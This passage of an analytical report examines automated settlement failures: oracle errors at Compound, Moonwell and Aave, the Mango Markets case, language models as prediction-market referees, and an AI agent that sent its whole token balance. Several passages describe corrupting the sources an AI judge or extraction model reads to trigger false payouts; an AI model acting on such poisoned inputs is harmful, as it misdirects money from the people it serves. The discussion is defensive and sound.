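Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue in their brief of 22 December that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also argue that Mango's algorithm was no different in principle from the software banks use to approve loans, and that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

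The acquittal was a narrower victory than it seemed to supporters of "code is law", the idea that anything a contract's code permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court didn't treat what Mango's code allowed as relevant to trades on other platforms, where the alleged manipulation of the token's price took place.

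The judge's point about measurement matters more for automated settlement. When software gathers its own information, a person can profit from false information without making a statement to anyone. Fraud law mostly deals with statements, so it doesn't fit such cases well.

### Compound: an honest feed from one exchange

A price can be unrepresentative even if nobody manipulates it. On 26 November 2020, the dollar stablecoin DAI briefly traded at about $1.30 on Coinbase's exchange while staying much closer to a dollar in most other markets. The lending platform Compound relied mainly on Coinbase for its DAI price, so its contracts valued DAI debts about 30% higher, which led to nearly $90 million in liquidations. It remains unclear whether anyone pushed the price up deliberately.

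The borrower in the Harrow Mills example would have narrowly avoided liquidation, since a debt of 24,000 DAI would have risen to $31,200, or 78% of the collateral. Someone who had borrowed the full 28,000 would have reached 91% and lost part of their collateral, even though the debt and the collateral had their normal dollar values almost everywhere else.

### Moonwell: a missing multiplication and AI-assisted code

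On 15 February 2026, the lending platform Moonwell switched several markets to new oracle contracts. One market was for cbETH, a token that represents ether, Ethereum's currency, plus the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. To get the dollar price, software has to multiply 1.12 by the price of ether. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the new configuration left out that step, so the contracts treated a price in ether as a price in dollars and valued cbETH at $1.12, a unit error like the one at Bithumb.

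Bots repaid small debts and seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. A few other users borrowed the underpriced token against very little collateral. This left Moonwell with $1.78 million of bad debt. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported a proposal to compensate 181 affected users from the platform's treasury and future fees.

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the problem within four minutes and cut the limit on new cbETH loans to almost nothing. But liquidations continued, because replacing the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Such a delay gives people time to find a bad change before it takes effect, but here 99.1% of the votes had favoured the faulty configuration, and the delay then held up the repair.

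The incident became well known because the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as a co-author. Rekt, an anonymous publication, states that "The AI made the error", but the contributions it attributes to Claude all concern other things, such as validating number formats and removing unused code. One was a test that the price was greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. This evidence shows that Claude worked on the change and didn't flag the missing multiplication, but not that Claude introduced the mistake.

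GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, and human reviewers also checked the files without catching the error. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. The auditor still criticized Moonwell for not testing the change rigorously enough. That criticism seems fair, because a test comparing the new price with the old one would have caught the error immediately, whoever wrote the code.

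Moonwell got an earlier warning of this in November 2025, when its oracle reported that a token normally worth about one ether was worth 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Someone borrowed against that price within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

### Aave: a protective cap that set a false price

Aave, a larger lending platform, has a safeguard that should block an inflated price like that one, but on 10 March 2026 the safeguard produced a false price.

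It applies to tokens such as wstETH, which is similar to cbETH and slowly gains value against ether as it earns rewards. Since the gain is gradual, Aave's contracts put a ceiling on the exchange rate:

ceiling = reference rate + growth allowed since the reference date

If the market rate is above the ceiling, the contracts use the ceiling instead. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, by the risk manager that ran this system for Aave, describes what went wrong:

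1. The reference rate stored on the blockchain was 1.1572 and more than a year out of date. Chaos Labs' software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier.
2. The contract allowed the reference rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919.
3. The contract had no such limit on the reference date, so the date moved all the way to seven days earlier.
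4. The ceiling was therefore 1.1919 plus seven days of growth, or about 1.1939. The real rate was about 1.229.

The contracts undervalued wstETH by 2.85%. Some users had borrowed so close to their limits that this error exposed them to liquidation, and liquidators took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. The liquidators gained roughly 499 ether at the borrowers' expense. Aave had no bad debt, recovered about 141 ether and said it would compensate users for the rest, using its treasury if necessary.

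Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but described the cause as a mismatch between its software and the contract's limits rather than a flaw in the system's design. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, by another of Aave's risk advisers, replied that the 3% limit was a known, fixed property of the contract, so the software should have allowed for it. The update was the first from a newly deployed automated agent, and Rekt's *Aave* reports that it took effect one block later without manual review. Neither post-mortem describes the agent as using a language model.

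LlamaRisk has the better argument. Comparing the proposed ceiling (1.1939) with the current rate (1.229) would have exposed the problem before the update went out, and Chaos Labs said afterwards that it was adding a check of this kind. LlamaRisk has an interest here, because it also asked for the power to co-sign future updates. But it reasonably complains that outsiders can see only what the agent writes to the blockchain, not the code that determines what it writes.

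### What a program's owner is supposed to know

At Moonwell, bots took tokens worth $2,200 for about a dollar. A person who did the same might have to return them, because in many legal systems a contract can fail if one side knows that the other is making a serious mistake. A program doesn't know anything in this sense, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight after a password change cut its own trading program off from prices on other exchanges, and the program stopped placing orders. This left almost no orders in the ether-bitcoin market. Quoine's platform then flagged some customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer.

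The main offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used a fallback price its programmer had set in advance of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the usual rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court ruled for B2C2 by a majority. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result, so the majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the writing of the program until the contract was made. The majority asked whether the programmer had known, or ought to have known, that anyone accepting such a price would be making a mistake, and had meant to exploit it. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback to protect the firm when data ran short,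 and the majority found no intention to exploit a mistake. Completed trades were also irreversible under Quoine's own terms.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the normal rate would have realised that something had gone badly wrong. His test is closer to how most people would judge the case, but the majority's gives firms more certainty that an automated trade will stand.

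Under the majority's test, someone who wrote a bot to find broken price feeds would be in a much weaker position than someone who wrote an ordinary liquidation bot, even if both made identical trades at Moonwell. The ruling fits language models less well because the person who writes a model's instructions doesn't choose a fallback price or foresee each output. The trial judge in the same case left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

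### Defences and what they cost

Kota cites losses of more than $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. More recent research is less complete. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) catalogues attacks on bridges, which move tokens between blockchains. It attributes a $1.65 million loss at Allbridge Core in July 2026 to oracle manipulation and a $292 million loss at KelpDAO in April to forged attestations. Neither source's category of oracle manipulation covers accidents like those at Moonwell and Aave.

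A contract can take the median of prices from several exchanges. If five exchanges quote DAI at $1.00, $1.00, $1.01, $1.02 and $1.30, the median is $1.01 and the average is about $1.07. Someone trying to distort the median has to move at least three of the five prices. A median would probably have prevented most of Compound's liquidations, but it works badly for a token like MNGO that trades very little anywhere, because one person may be able to move every market used in the median, and some of the quotes may be stale. The safest choice is often to lend very little against such a token, which makes the platform less useful to the people who hold it.

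Another defence is to average the price over time, so that a brief spike has less effect. Suppose Harrow Mills tokens trade at $40 after the split, then jump to $400 for three minutes. A 30-minute average would peak at:

(27 × 40 + 3 × 400) ÷ 30 = $76

That is much better than $400 but still nearly double the real price. The average is also slow to reflect a real fall. If the tokens drop to $20 and stay there, the average is still $30 a quarter of an hour later. The borrower in the example now has 1,000 tokens and a debt of $24,000, so liquidation begins when the average falls below $30. By then the collateral is worth only $20,000, and the lenders have already lost money. Caldarelli notes more generally that an outlier may be correct and that an average may differ from the true value at any particular moment.

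Limits on how far a price may move would have stopped both of Moonwell's errors, since one cut a price by 99.9% and the other multiplied a price by more than a million. But a limit can keep a false price in place when the market really moves. In May 2022, the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. Chainlink's feed stopped at its minimum of about $0.10 while the market price kept falling, and users of the lending platform Venus borrowed against LUNA at the higher price. Venus lost around $11 million.

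Aave's users asked whether a circuit breaker could pause liquidations when the price in use fell abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could disable the ceiling when it was most needed. If someone inflated the market rate for wstETH to 2.0, the ceiling would correctly hold the contract's price far below it. A circuit breaker that checked only the gap between the two figures couldn't distinguish that attack from the March accident. A pause also leaves lenders exposed if the collateral keeps losing value, and whoever can trigger it has considerable power over everyone else's loans.

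### What carries over to extracted records

Anyone whose profit depends on a record has a reason to influence its source. Eisenberg could change the market price that the oracle and Mango's code relied on, so he didn't need to tamper with either. Likewise, someone who can influence the announcement a language model reads could get the software to pay a false Harrow Mills dividend without access to the model. The incentive grows with the amount of money that depends on the record, so a source that was trustworthy when clerks read it may attract forgers once payments follow automatically.

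Distorting a document may also be cheaper than moving a market price. To move a price, a manipulator has to make trades that lose money unless the rest of the plan works, and other traders profit by pushing the price back. A forged press release requires no capital, and nobody earns money automatically by correcting it. But it is plainly a false statement, so prosecutors would avoid the difficulty that led to Eisenberg's acquittal.

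The statistical defences used for price feeds work poorly for corporate announcements. A median needs several independent observations, but a company announces its split ratio only once. Averaging is worse, because the average of two-for-one and three-for-one is a ratio the company never announced. Limits on change are more useful and can catch a dividend ten times the last one, but like other ceilings they catch only large errors.

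Corrected announcements offer a closer parallel to the Aave case. Aave's contract combined a rate and a date that were each acceptable but didn't belong together. Similarly, if Harrow Mills revises both the amount and the record date of a dividend, software that updates only one of them will produce a record that matches neither the original announcement nor the correction. The software should replace the whole record at once or reject the whole update.

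If a check fails, a custodian's software can also leave the field empty and hold the payment, because a dividend can usually wait. Aave's contracts lacked this option because a lending platform needs a price at every moment. When the market rate exceeded the ceiling, the contracts substituted their own figure and continued.

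## Prediction markets settled by language models

A prediction market needs only one answer and can wait hours or days for it, unlike a lending platform. On Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, people trade "yes" and "no" shares in questions such as whether two countries will sign a peace deal. When the question is settled, each winning share pays $1 and losing shares pay nothing. Several groups have tested whether language models could read the news and decide which side won.

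### How Polymarket settles a bet

Every market has written rules that name a source, an end date and the treatment of awkward cases. According to the documentation that Polymarket had online in late November 2026, most markets then settle as follows:

1. A proposer selects the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone may dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
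3. If somebody disputes it, a second round begins with a new proposal.
4. If somebody disputes that proposal too, the question goes to people who hold the tokens of UMA, a separate oracle service. They debate it online for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days in total to resolve. According to the documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported a change that restricts proposals to an approved list. The list began with 37 addresses belonging to employees of Polymarket, employees of the organisation behind UMA, and users with a good record. Anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome.

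Short-term bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall are settled fully automatically, but without a language model. Software compares two average prices supplied by Chainlink and pays the winners, with no proposal or dispute window.

Polymarket told Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, that only 0.21% of its markets had reached a vote over the previous 12 months. If that total includes the automated cryptocurrency bets, which nobody can dispute, the share among the other markets is higher. Votes and disputes are also increasing as the platform grows. UMA's voters decided 354 Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. By mid-May, more than 1,150 markets had triggered disputes that year, already more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model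 Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The contracts disputed in April alone had a trading volume of more than $1 billion, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026).

### Voters with money on the answer

UMA's voters are anonymous, and each token carries one vote. Voters in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority, which is supposed to make dishonest votes expensive. But the penalty depends on how other people vote, not on what happened, so a voter who expects the largest holders to get a question wrong does better by voting with them.

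A market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how much voters watch one another. Trump told reporters they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5% when a voter with about 10% of the vote announced support for that side. Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "no".

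Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. Chepkova summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome. Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote over four months and found that some voters had live bets in 36 of them. Those voters always voted for the side they had bet on.

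This doesn't prove that the bets determined the votes, because someone who thinks the answer is "yes" will naturally bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any result. A voter known as Scout, whom a token-pooling group removed from its committee after manipulation allegations, defended the practice, telling the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". According to ReadOn, in *Strange Judges*, Scout denied wrongdoing and argued that voters with nothing at stake spend five minutes at most on research. That may well be true, but it's a poor defence of a system for settling disputes, because it means that the voters who study a dispute most carefully also profit from a particular outcome.

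Voting power is also concentrated, with the ten largest wallets holding more than half of it in most disputes. Gensyn, a company developing an alternative, describes in *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* a market on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. By its account, one holder with more than 25% of the tokens forced a "yes" without any evidence of a deal, and $7 million in bets settled that way. In July, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. Much of a language model's appeal as a referee is that it holds no tokens and places no bets.

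### What the accuracy tests measured

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a test of GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume. One part of the system rewrote each question with explicit dates, another searched the web and collected full pages, and a third reasoned from those pages to an answer. The system was right 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% accuracy on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics.

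Chainlink attributes much of the difference to time. An American football game has an official result, but a model deciding whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March has to find every post and count only those from that month. News articles rarely contain such a count.

An accuracy of 89.3% means that about 178 of the 1,660 answers were wrong, though newer models would probably do better. The average also depends heavily on the mix of questions. If half had been about sports and half about politics, the same system would have scored 92%. Chainlink doesn't report whether the search could return pages published after a market had settled, some of which would have revealed the result.

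UMA (2025) built its Optimistic Truth Bot to do the proposer's job. The bot has three layers:

- A router reads the question and chooses a method.
- Solvers look for the answer. One searches the web, and another writes code to fetch scores or prices directly from a data provider.
- An overseer looks for signs of made-up facts, compares the answer with the market's own prices, and can send the question back with new instructions.

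Comparing the answer with market prices is a cheap way to spot blunders, but it also gives traders a little influence over their referee.

In June 2025, after more than 3,000 markets, the bot's accuracy was about 78%. It scored 99.3% on sports and asset prices, and 72% on markets about how often someone would say a particular word. The bot can answer "yes", "no", "even split" or "too early", and UMA designed it to avoid answers that can't be fully supported. Excluding the "even split" and "too early" cases raised its accuracy to 95%. That figure is generous because a proposer's job includes deciding whether an event is over. UMA attributes more than 80% of disputes to premature proposals.

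UMA had run similar experiments about every six months for two years and considered this the first with really promising results. Even so, it didn't let the bot submit proposals to the blockchain. The bot published its recommendations on X while people made the proposals, and UMA planned to connect the bot to the blockchain later if its accuracy improved.

For comparison, UMA points out that 98.2% of human proposals went undisputed, but that figure includes any wrong proposals that everyone overlooked.

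Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on harder questions, from 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since settled. They asked each model each question three times and told it to search only for information from before the decision. DeepSeek V3.1's majority answer matched the final outcome in 89.6% of the markets. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, while two versions of GPT-4o scored 78% and 71%.

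Wen and colleagues conclude that a model can partly stand in for the token holders' vote. However, they describe the typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and then settlement, which under Polymarket's rules never reaches a vote. Many of the 259 markets may have been disputed only because someone proposed an outcome too early, with the answer becoming obvious a day later. Matching those outcomes is much easier than matching the result of a contested vote.

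The models were poor at predicting disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four of them only the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which were later disputed. The models were right 40–57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that disputes arise more from events than from unclear wording. A simpler explanation for at least some of the result is that nobody can tell from a market's rules that a proposer will be impatient.

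| Test | Questions | Answers that matched the final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chainlink | 1,660 outcomes from high-volume markets | 89.3% |
| UMA's bot | More than 3,000 markets | About 78% |
| UMA's bot | The same, without even splits and "too early" | 95% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed markets | 71–90%, depending on the model |

These tests treated the platform's final outcome as the correct answer, and Kota's experiment with several models did the same with Kalshi's decisions. A perfect score would therefore show only that the model was as reliable as the process it was meant to replace. A model that correctly refused to recognise the minerals deal would have been marked wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's model disagreed with the final outcome in 27 markets, and the study doesn't establish which side was right in any of them.

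### Fixing the model before anyone bets

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, proposes giving the model the decision itself. Its author, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, would have whoever creates a market choose the exact version of a model, the exact prompt and the sources that the model may consult. A blockchain would record a commitment to these choices. Traders could inspect them before betting, and at the end the model would run once and determine who gets paid.

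Hall argues that traders would know the whole procedure in advance and that nobody could change it halfway through. The model would have no stake in the result and couldn't take a bribe. A manipulator would have to corrupt the model's sources or training data, which Hall expects to be harder than bribing a voter.

Anyone could also study a fixed model by running it with the same prompt on imagined news reports to learn how it decides borderline cases. Hall accepts that models make mistakes but thinks traders can allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, since everyone can run the same tests, but it is less convincing as a defence of the market. Hall complains that under a bad process, prices reflect traders' guesses about the ruling as well as the chance of the event. Traders who price in a model's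 quirks are also guessing about the ruling. Somebody who bought "yes" shares as insurance against a real event could lose because of a quirk they did not know about.

People can also influence what the model reads. Hall describes a market on territory in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to affect the result. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris that relied on one airport sensor. In April 2026, the sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, a trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities began looking into possible tampering. Hall proposes using several varied sources, which helps when they gather their information separately. But a model that searches the open web may also find a growing amount of invented news. CJR (2026) reported that Polymarket's website carried AI-written news timelines that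 cited stories nobody had published.

Hall's design is weakest at correcting errors. He leaves people to decide what happens when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. If they can overrule it after the bets are in, the procedure is no longer fixed, and traders have to worry about those people's interests again. Otherwise, a plain misreading determines who gets the money.

Gensyn's proposal is a compromise. The model answers first, and token holders can overturn its answer, but only by a very large majority. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. When the model is right, a manipulator needs α of the votes to impose a wrong answer. When the model is wrong, a manipulator who likes the wrong answer needs only about 1 − α of the votes to block the correction. Gensyn measures the design's vulnerability as the larger of these two numbers:

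(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

Each number is the chance of one of the situations multiplied by the share of votes that the manipulator can do without. The larger number is smallest when α = 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that means requiring a 95% majority, which gives a vulnerability of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A simple majority would give 0.475.

The improvement depends on the model being right. With a 95% threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can keep a wrong answer from being overturned. Since the ten largest wallets hold more than half the votes in most disputes, they average over 5% each, so one large holder could often do this. The 5% error rate is also an average over all questions. Gensyn concedes that models' mistakes cluster in particular subjects and that outsiders can learn which ones. On a type of question that the model gets wrong half the time,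 the formula recommends a simple majority, which is the present system. Gensyn suggests varying the threshold with the model's stated confidence, but this works only if the confidence is accurate.

### When is a suit a suit?

In some disputes, everyone has the same evidence. In 2025, Polymarket asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post, among others, described the outfit as a suit. Other people objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match. Traders disputed proposals for both answers, and UMA's voters chose "no". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the trading volume at $242 million, when all of UMA's tokens were worth $95 million.

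If asked whether major news outlets called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit, a competent language model would have found their reports and answered "yes". If asked whether he wore a matching jacket and trousers with a tie, it would have answered "no". Both answers would be accurate, and using a more capable model wouldn't settle which question the traders thought they were betting on.

Hall's approach would have helped if the prompt had included a definition of a suit, because traders could have read it before they bet. But anyone who thought to define a suit could have done so in the ordinary rules, where human voters would have used the definition too. For example, the rules could have required that three of five named news organisations call the outfit a suit. Gensyn also recommends more precise wording for this kind of dispute, rather than a different oracle. A model could usefully list the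 possible readings of a draft before the market opens, although Wen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it would find them all.

Even careful rules leave gaps. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", according to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). Another market, covered by The Defiant, was on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell some in May. Traders disagreed over whether the company also had to disclose the sale by the end of the month. Polymarket didn't publish a clarification until 1 June, and this cost one trader $500,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

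An unambiguous rule can also produce a result that few people wanted. Hall cites a market on when a US government shutdown would end, which was settled using a government agency's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its page until the 13th, so people who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model that followed the rules perfectly would have made the same decision.

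### Who has the last word in December 2026

On Polymarket's international platform, token holders still decide contested questions. The process was in use on 6 December, when EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that people had challenged two "yes" proposals in the same market. The documentation doesn't mention a language model at any stage. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, told Devor that it keeps the final say on all its markets.

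Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes an automated system the company "is building" for subjective questions, which would combine several data providers, trading data and leading AI models. It doesn't present the system as live. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) reviews over a hundred projects, and the nine systems it compares in detail rely on votes, arbiters or proposals that stand unless someone disputes them. With so many small projects, some may already pay out on a model's answer.

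A language model's answer can also settle a real-money market without any platform adopting the model. Polymarket's rules cover the answer a proposer submits but not how the proposer arrived at it. An approved proposer could ask a language model, submit its answer and collect the reward. If nobody objected within two hours, the model's answer would in effect settle the market.

The losing side could then do very little. Traders can't challenge a proposal after it is accepted, according to PolymarketGuide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, an independent handbook. Polymarket once refunded traders because it thought UMA's voters had reached the wrong answer, but the refund was voluntary, and traders can't count on another.

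### What a dispute window catches

Prediction markets are unusually well suited to dispute windows because every wrong answer takes money from someone who can see the result. PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* discusses an Astros–Dodgers baseball market that still settled incorrectly, and notes that the system depends on someone being available to dispute a bad proposal. A two-hour window can pass without a dispute if the people who know the answer are asleep or have stopped watching.

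Traders also need enough at stake to justify a dispute. Suppose a trader holds winning shares worth $100, somebody proposes the wrong outcome, and disputing it requires a $750 bond. Ignoring any reward for a successful dispute, this is worthwhile only if the trader's chance of winning is above 750 ÷ 850, or about 88%. For someone with $100,000 at stake, the threshold is below 1%, so it can make sense for them to dispute an answer that is almost certainly correct. A flat bond therefore discourages small traders with good evidence much more than large traders with bad evidence. Small traders can ask others for help in the public debate on UMA's chat server.

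Automated proposals could make the dispute window less effective over time. If a model proposes thousands of answers and nearly all are right, people will stop checking them, as they do elsewhere when errors become rare. Some people considering a dispute might also ask a language model, which could make the same mistake as the proposer.

Chainlink argues that sufficiently reliable data makes dispute windows unnecessary, and that its approach can cut the wait for payment from an hour or two to less than five minutes. That is reasonable for a market on the price of bitcoin at three o'clock. But faster data doesn't help with a question such as whether peace is permanent, because the dispute window gives people time to argue about what the question means.

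Polymarket's dispute window would lose its main advantage if a custodian copied it for corporate actions. If a model records Harrow Mills's $0.25 dividend as $0.52, the customers about to be overpaid have no reason to complain, and the custodian doesn't know the record is wrong. Harrow Mills knows the right amount but probably isn't checking the custodian's records. If the record date is wrong instead, the fund owed the dividend has a reason to object, but it might not notice the error until the money fails to arrive.

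The custodian could send the extracted terms to Harrow Mills or its paying agent, which has the information, and allow a day for a response. For large payments, the custodian should hold the money until somebody at the company has confirmed the amount and date, even if the day passes without a reply.

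## An AI agent with its own wallet: the Lobstar Wilde transfer

When an AI agent has its own wallet, the language model's output is the payment order, and a transfer on a public blockchain can be final seconds later. Polymarket's traders, by comparison, get two hours to object to a proposed answer. On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of tokens but sent all 52.4 million it held.

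Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent. ForkLog reports that on 20 February he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent could make payments without anyone's approval, and it began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money in its replies on X. One of them, "treasure David", asked for 4 SOL, or just over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus.

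### A forgotten balance or a decimal error

pashpashpash's *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* is Pash's own account. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call was longer than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every further request. Pash had to start a new session. The agent still had its files, and it read its old conversations, so it resumed its habit of tipping beggars. But it had never written down that it already owned about 52 million tokens. It bought roughly $300 worth, checked its balance, took the whole balance to be the purchase, and sent everything.

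ForkLog reported a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number it got from another program and sent 52,439,000. Sikder (2026) reported the thousandfold error as fact in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*.

Pash's explanation fits the evidence better. The agent sent its entire balance, as it would if it mistook the balance for the purchase. If it had instead multiplied the right amount by 1,000, the intended gift would have had to be exactly a thousandth of the wallet's balance by coincidence. 52,439 tokens were also worth only about $250 at the time. Branch may have worked backwards from the amount sent.

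Pash had access to the transcripts, but outsiders have only his account of them. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention did bring in trading fees. According to Pash, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. The agent's explanation doesn't help much, since it posted that it had tried to send "four dollars" when the request was for four SOL.

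### Why the same tokens were worth $250,000, $440,000 and $40,000

ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 later, after the publicity had raised the price. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) gives a similar account, but SolanaFloor puts the value at $441,000 at the time of the transfer. The lower figure is more likely, because the agent mentioned a quarter of a million dollars in its post about the mistake.

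Treasure David sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000. The larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. That price applies to small trades, but selling 5% of a token's supply at once pushes it down.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Many blockchain exchanges trade from a pool of tokens and dollars, and set prices so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and $5,000, so each token costs half a cent. Someone sells it 5 million tokens, with a market value of $25,000. The pool now has 6 million tokens, so its dollars must fall to:

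(1,000,000 × 5,000) ÷ 6,000,000 = $833

The seller receives $4,167, or about 17% of the market value. Treasure David received $40,000, or 16% of $250,000. The actual sale may have worked differently, but Pash's agent could probably have raised closer to $40,000 than $250,000 by selling the tokens itself.

### Three checks that would have stopped the transfer

The simplest protection would have been a hard limit on each transfer. The agent's gifts were usually worth a few hundred dollars, so the wallet could have blocked anything above $1,000, or above 1% of its LOBSTAR. The percentage limit is more reliable for a thinly traded token, because a dollar limit depends on a market price that someone might distort, as happened at Mango Markets. The wallet's software has to enforce either limit, because an instruction to the model, such as Pash's to make no mistakes, can't block a transfer. The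 wallet would also need a daily limit, because an agent could still empty it with repeated small payments.

Reading the balance from the blockchain instead of relying on memory sounds like the obvious remedy, but Lobstar Wilde did check its live balance, and the figure was correct. It needed to compare two readings:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

$300 would have bought roughly 63,000 tokens at about half a cent each, and the trade confirmation would have shown the same number. Pash mentions that he already knew to check the balance before and after a transaction.

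The wallet could also have delayed unusually large transfers and alerted Pash, who instead found out when people began tagging him online. The tokens were sold so quickly that he had very little time to act, even if the recipient had been willing to return them. A delay without an alert would probably have achieved nothing, because the agent had no reason to reconsider.

None of these checks requires a more capable model. A better model might have flagged the mismatch between $300 and 5% of a token's supply, but the wallet can compare the two whether or not the model does. Software could likewise have made the comparison in the Samsung Securities and Bithumb cases, where people made the mistake. But these checks don't test whether the story about the uncle was true. If it was false and the agent had sent $300 as intended, the payment would have passed all three.

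### Signed mandates in Google's AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) limits an agent through mandates, signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them.

If the user is present, the merchant first signs the final order. The user then sees the order and the payment on a screen that no language model controls, and signs both. A user who will be absent signs only a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the final order with its own key. The merchant checks that the order meets the constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks that the payment does. Both must do this in deterministic code, even if they use language models elsewhere.

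AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints a user can set, including an amount range, a total budget and a list of allowed payees. The specification also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or the credential provider can bring an absent user back to approve the final order.

A mandate with a $500 limit would have blocked the LOBSTAR transfer. AP2 also protects against some extraction errors. A cryptographic hash ties the payment to the merchant's signed order, so an agent that misreads the price can't pay a different amount unnoticed.

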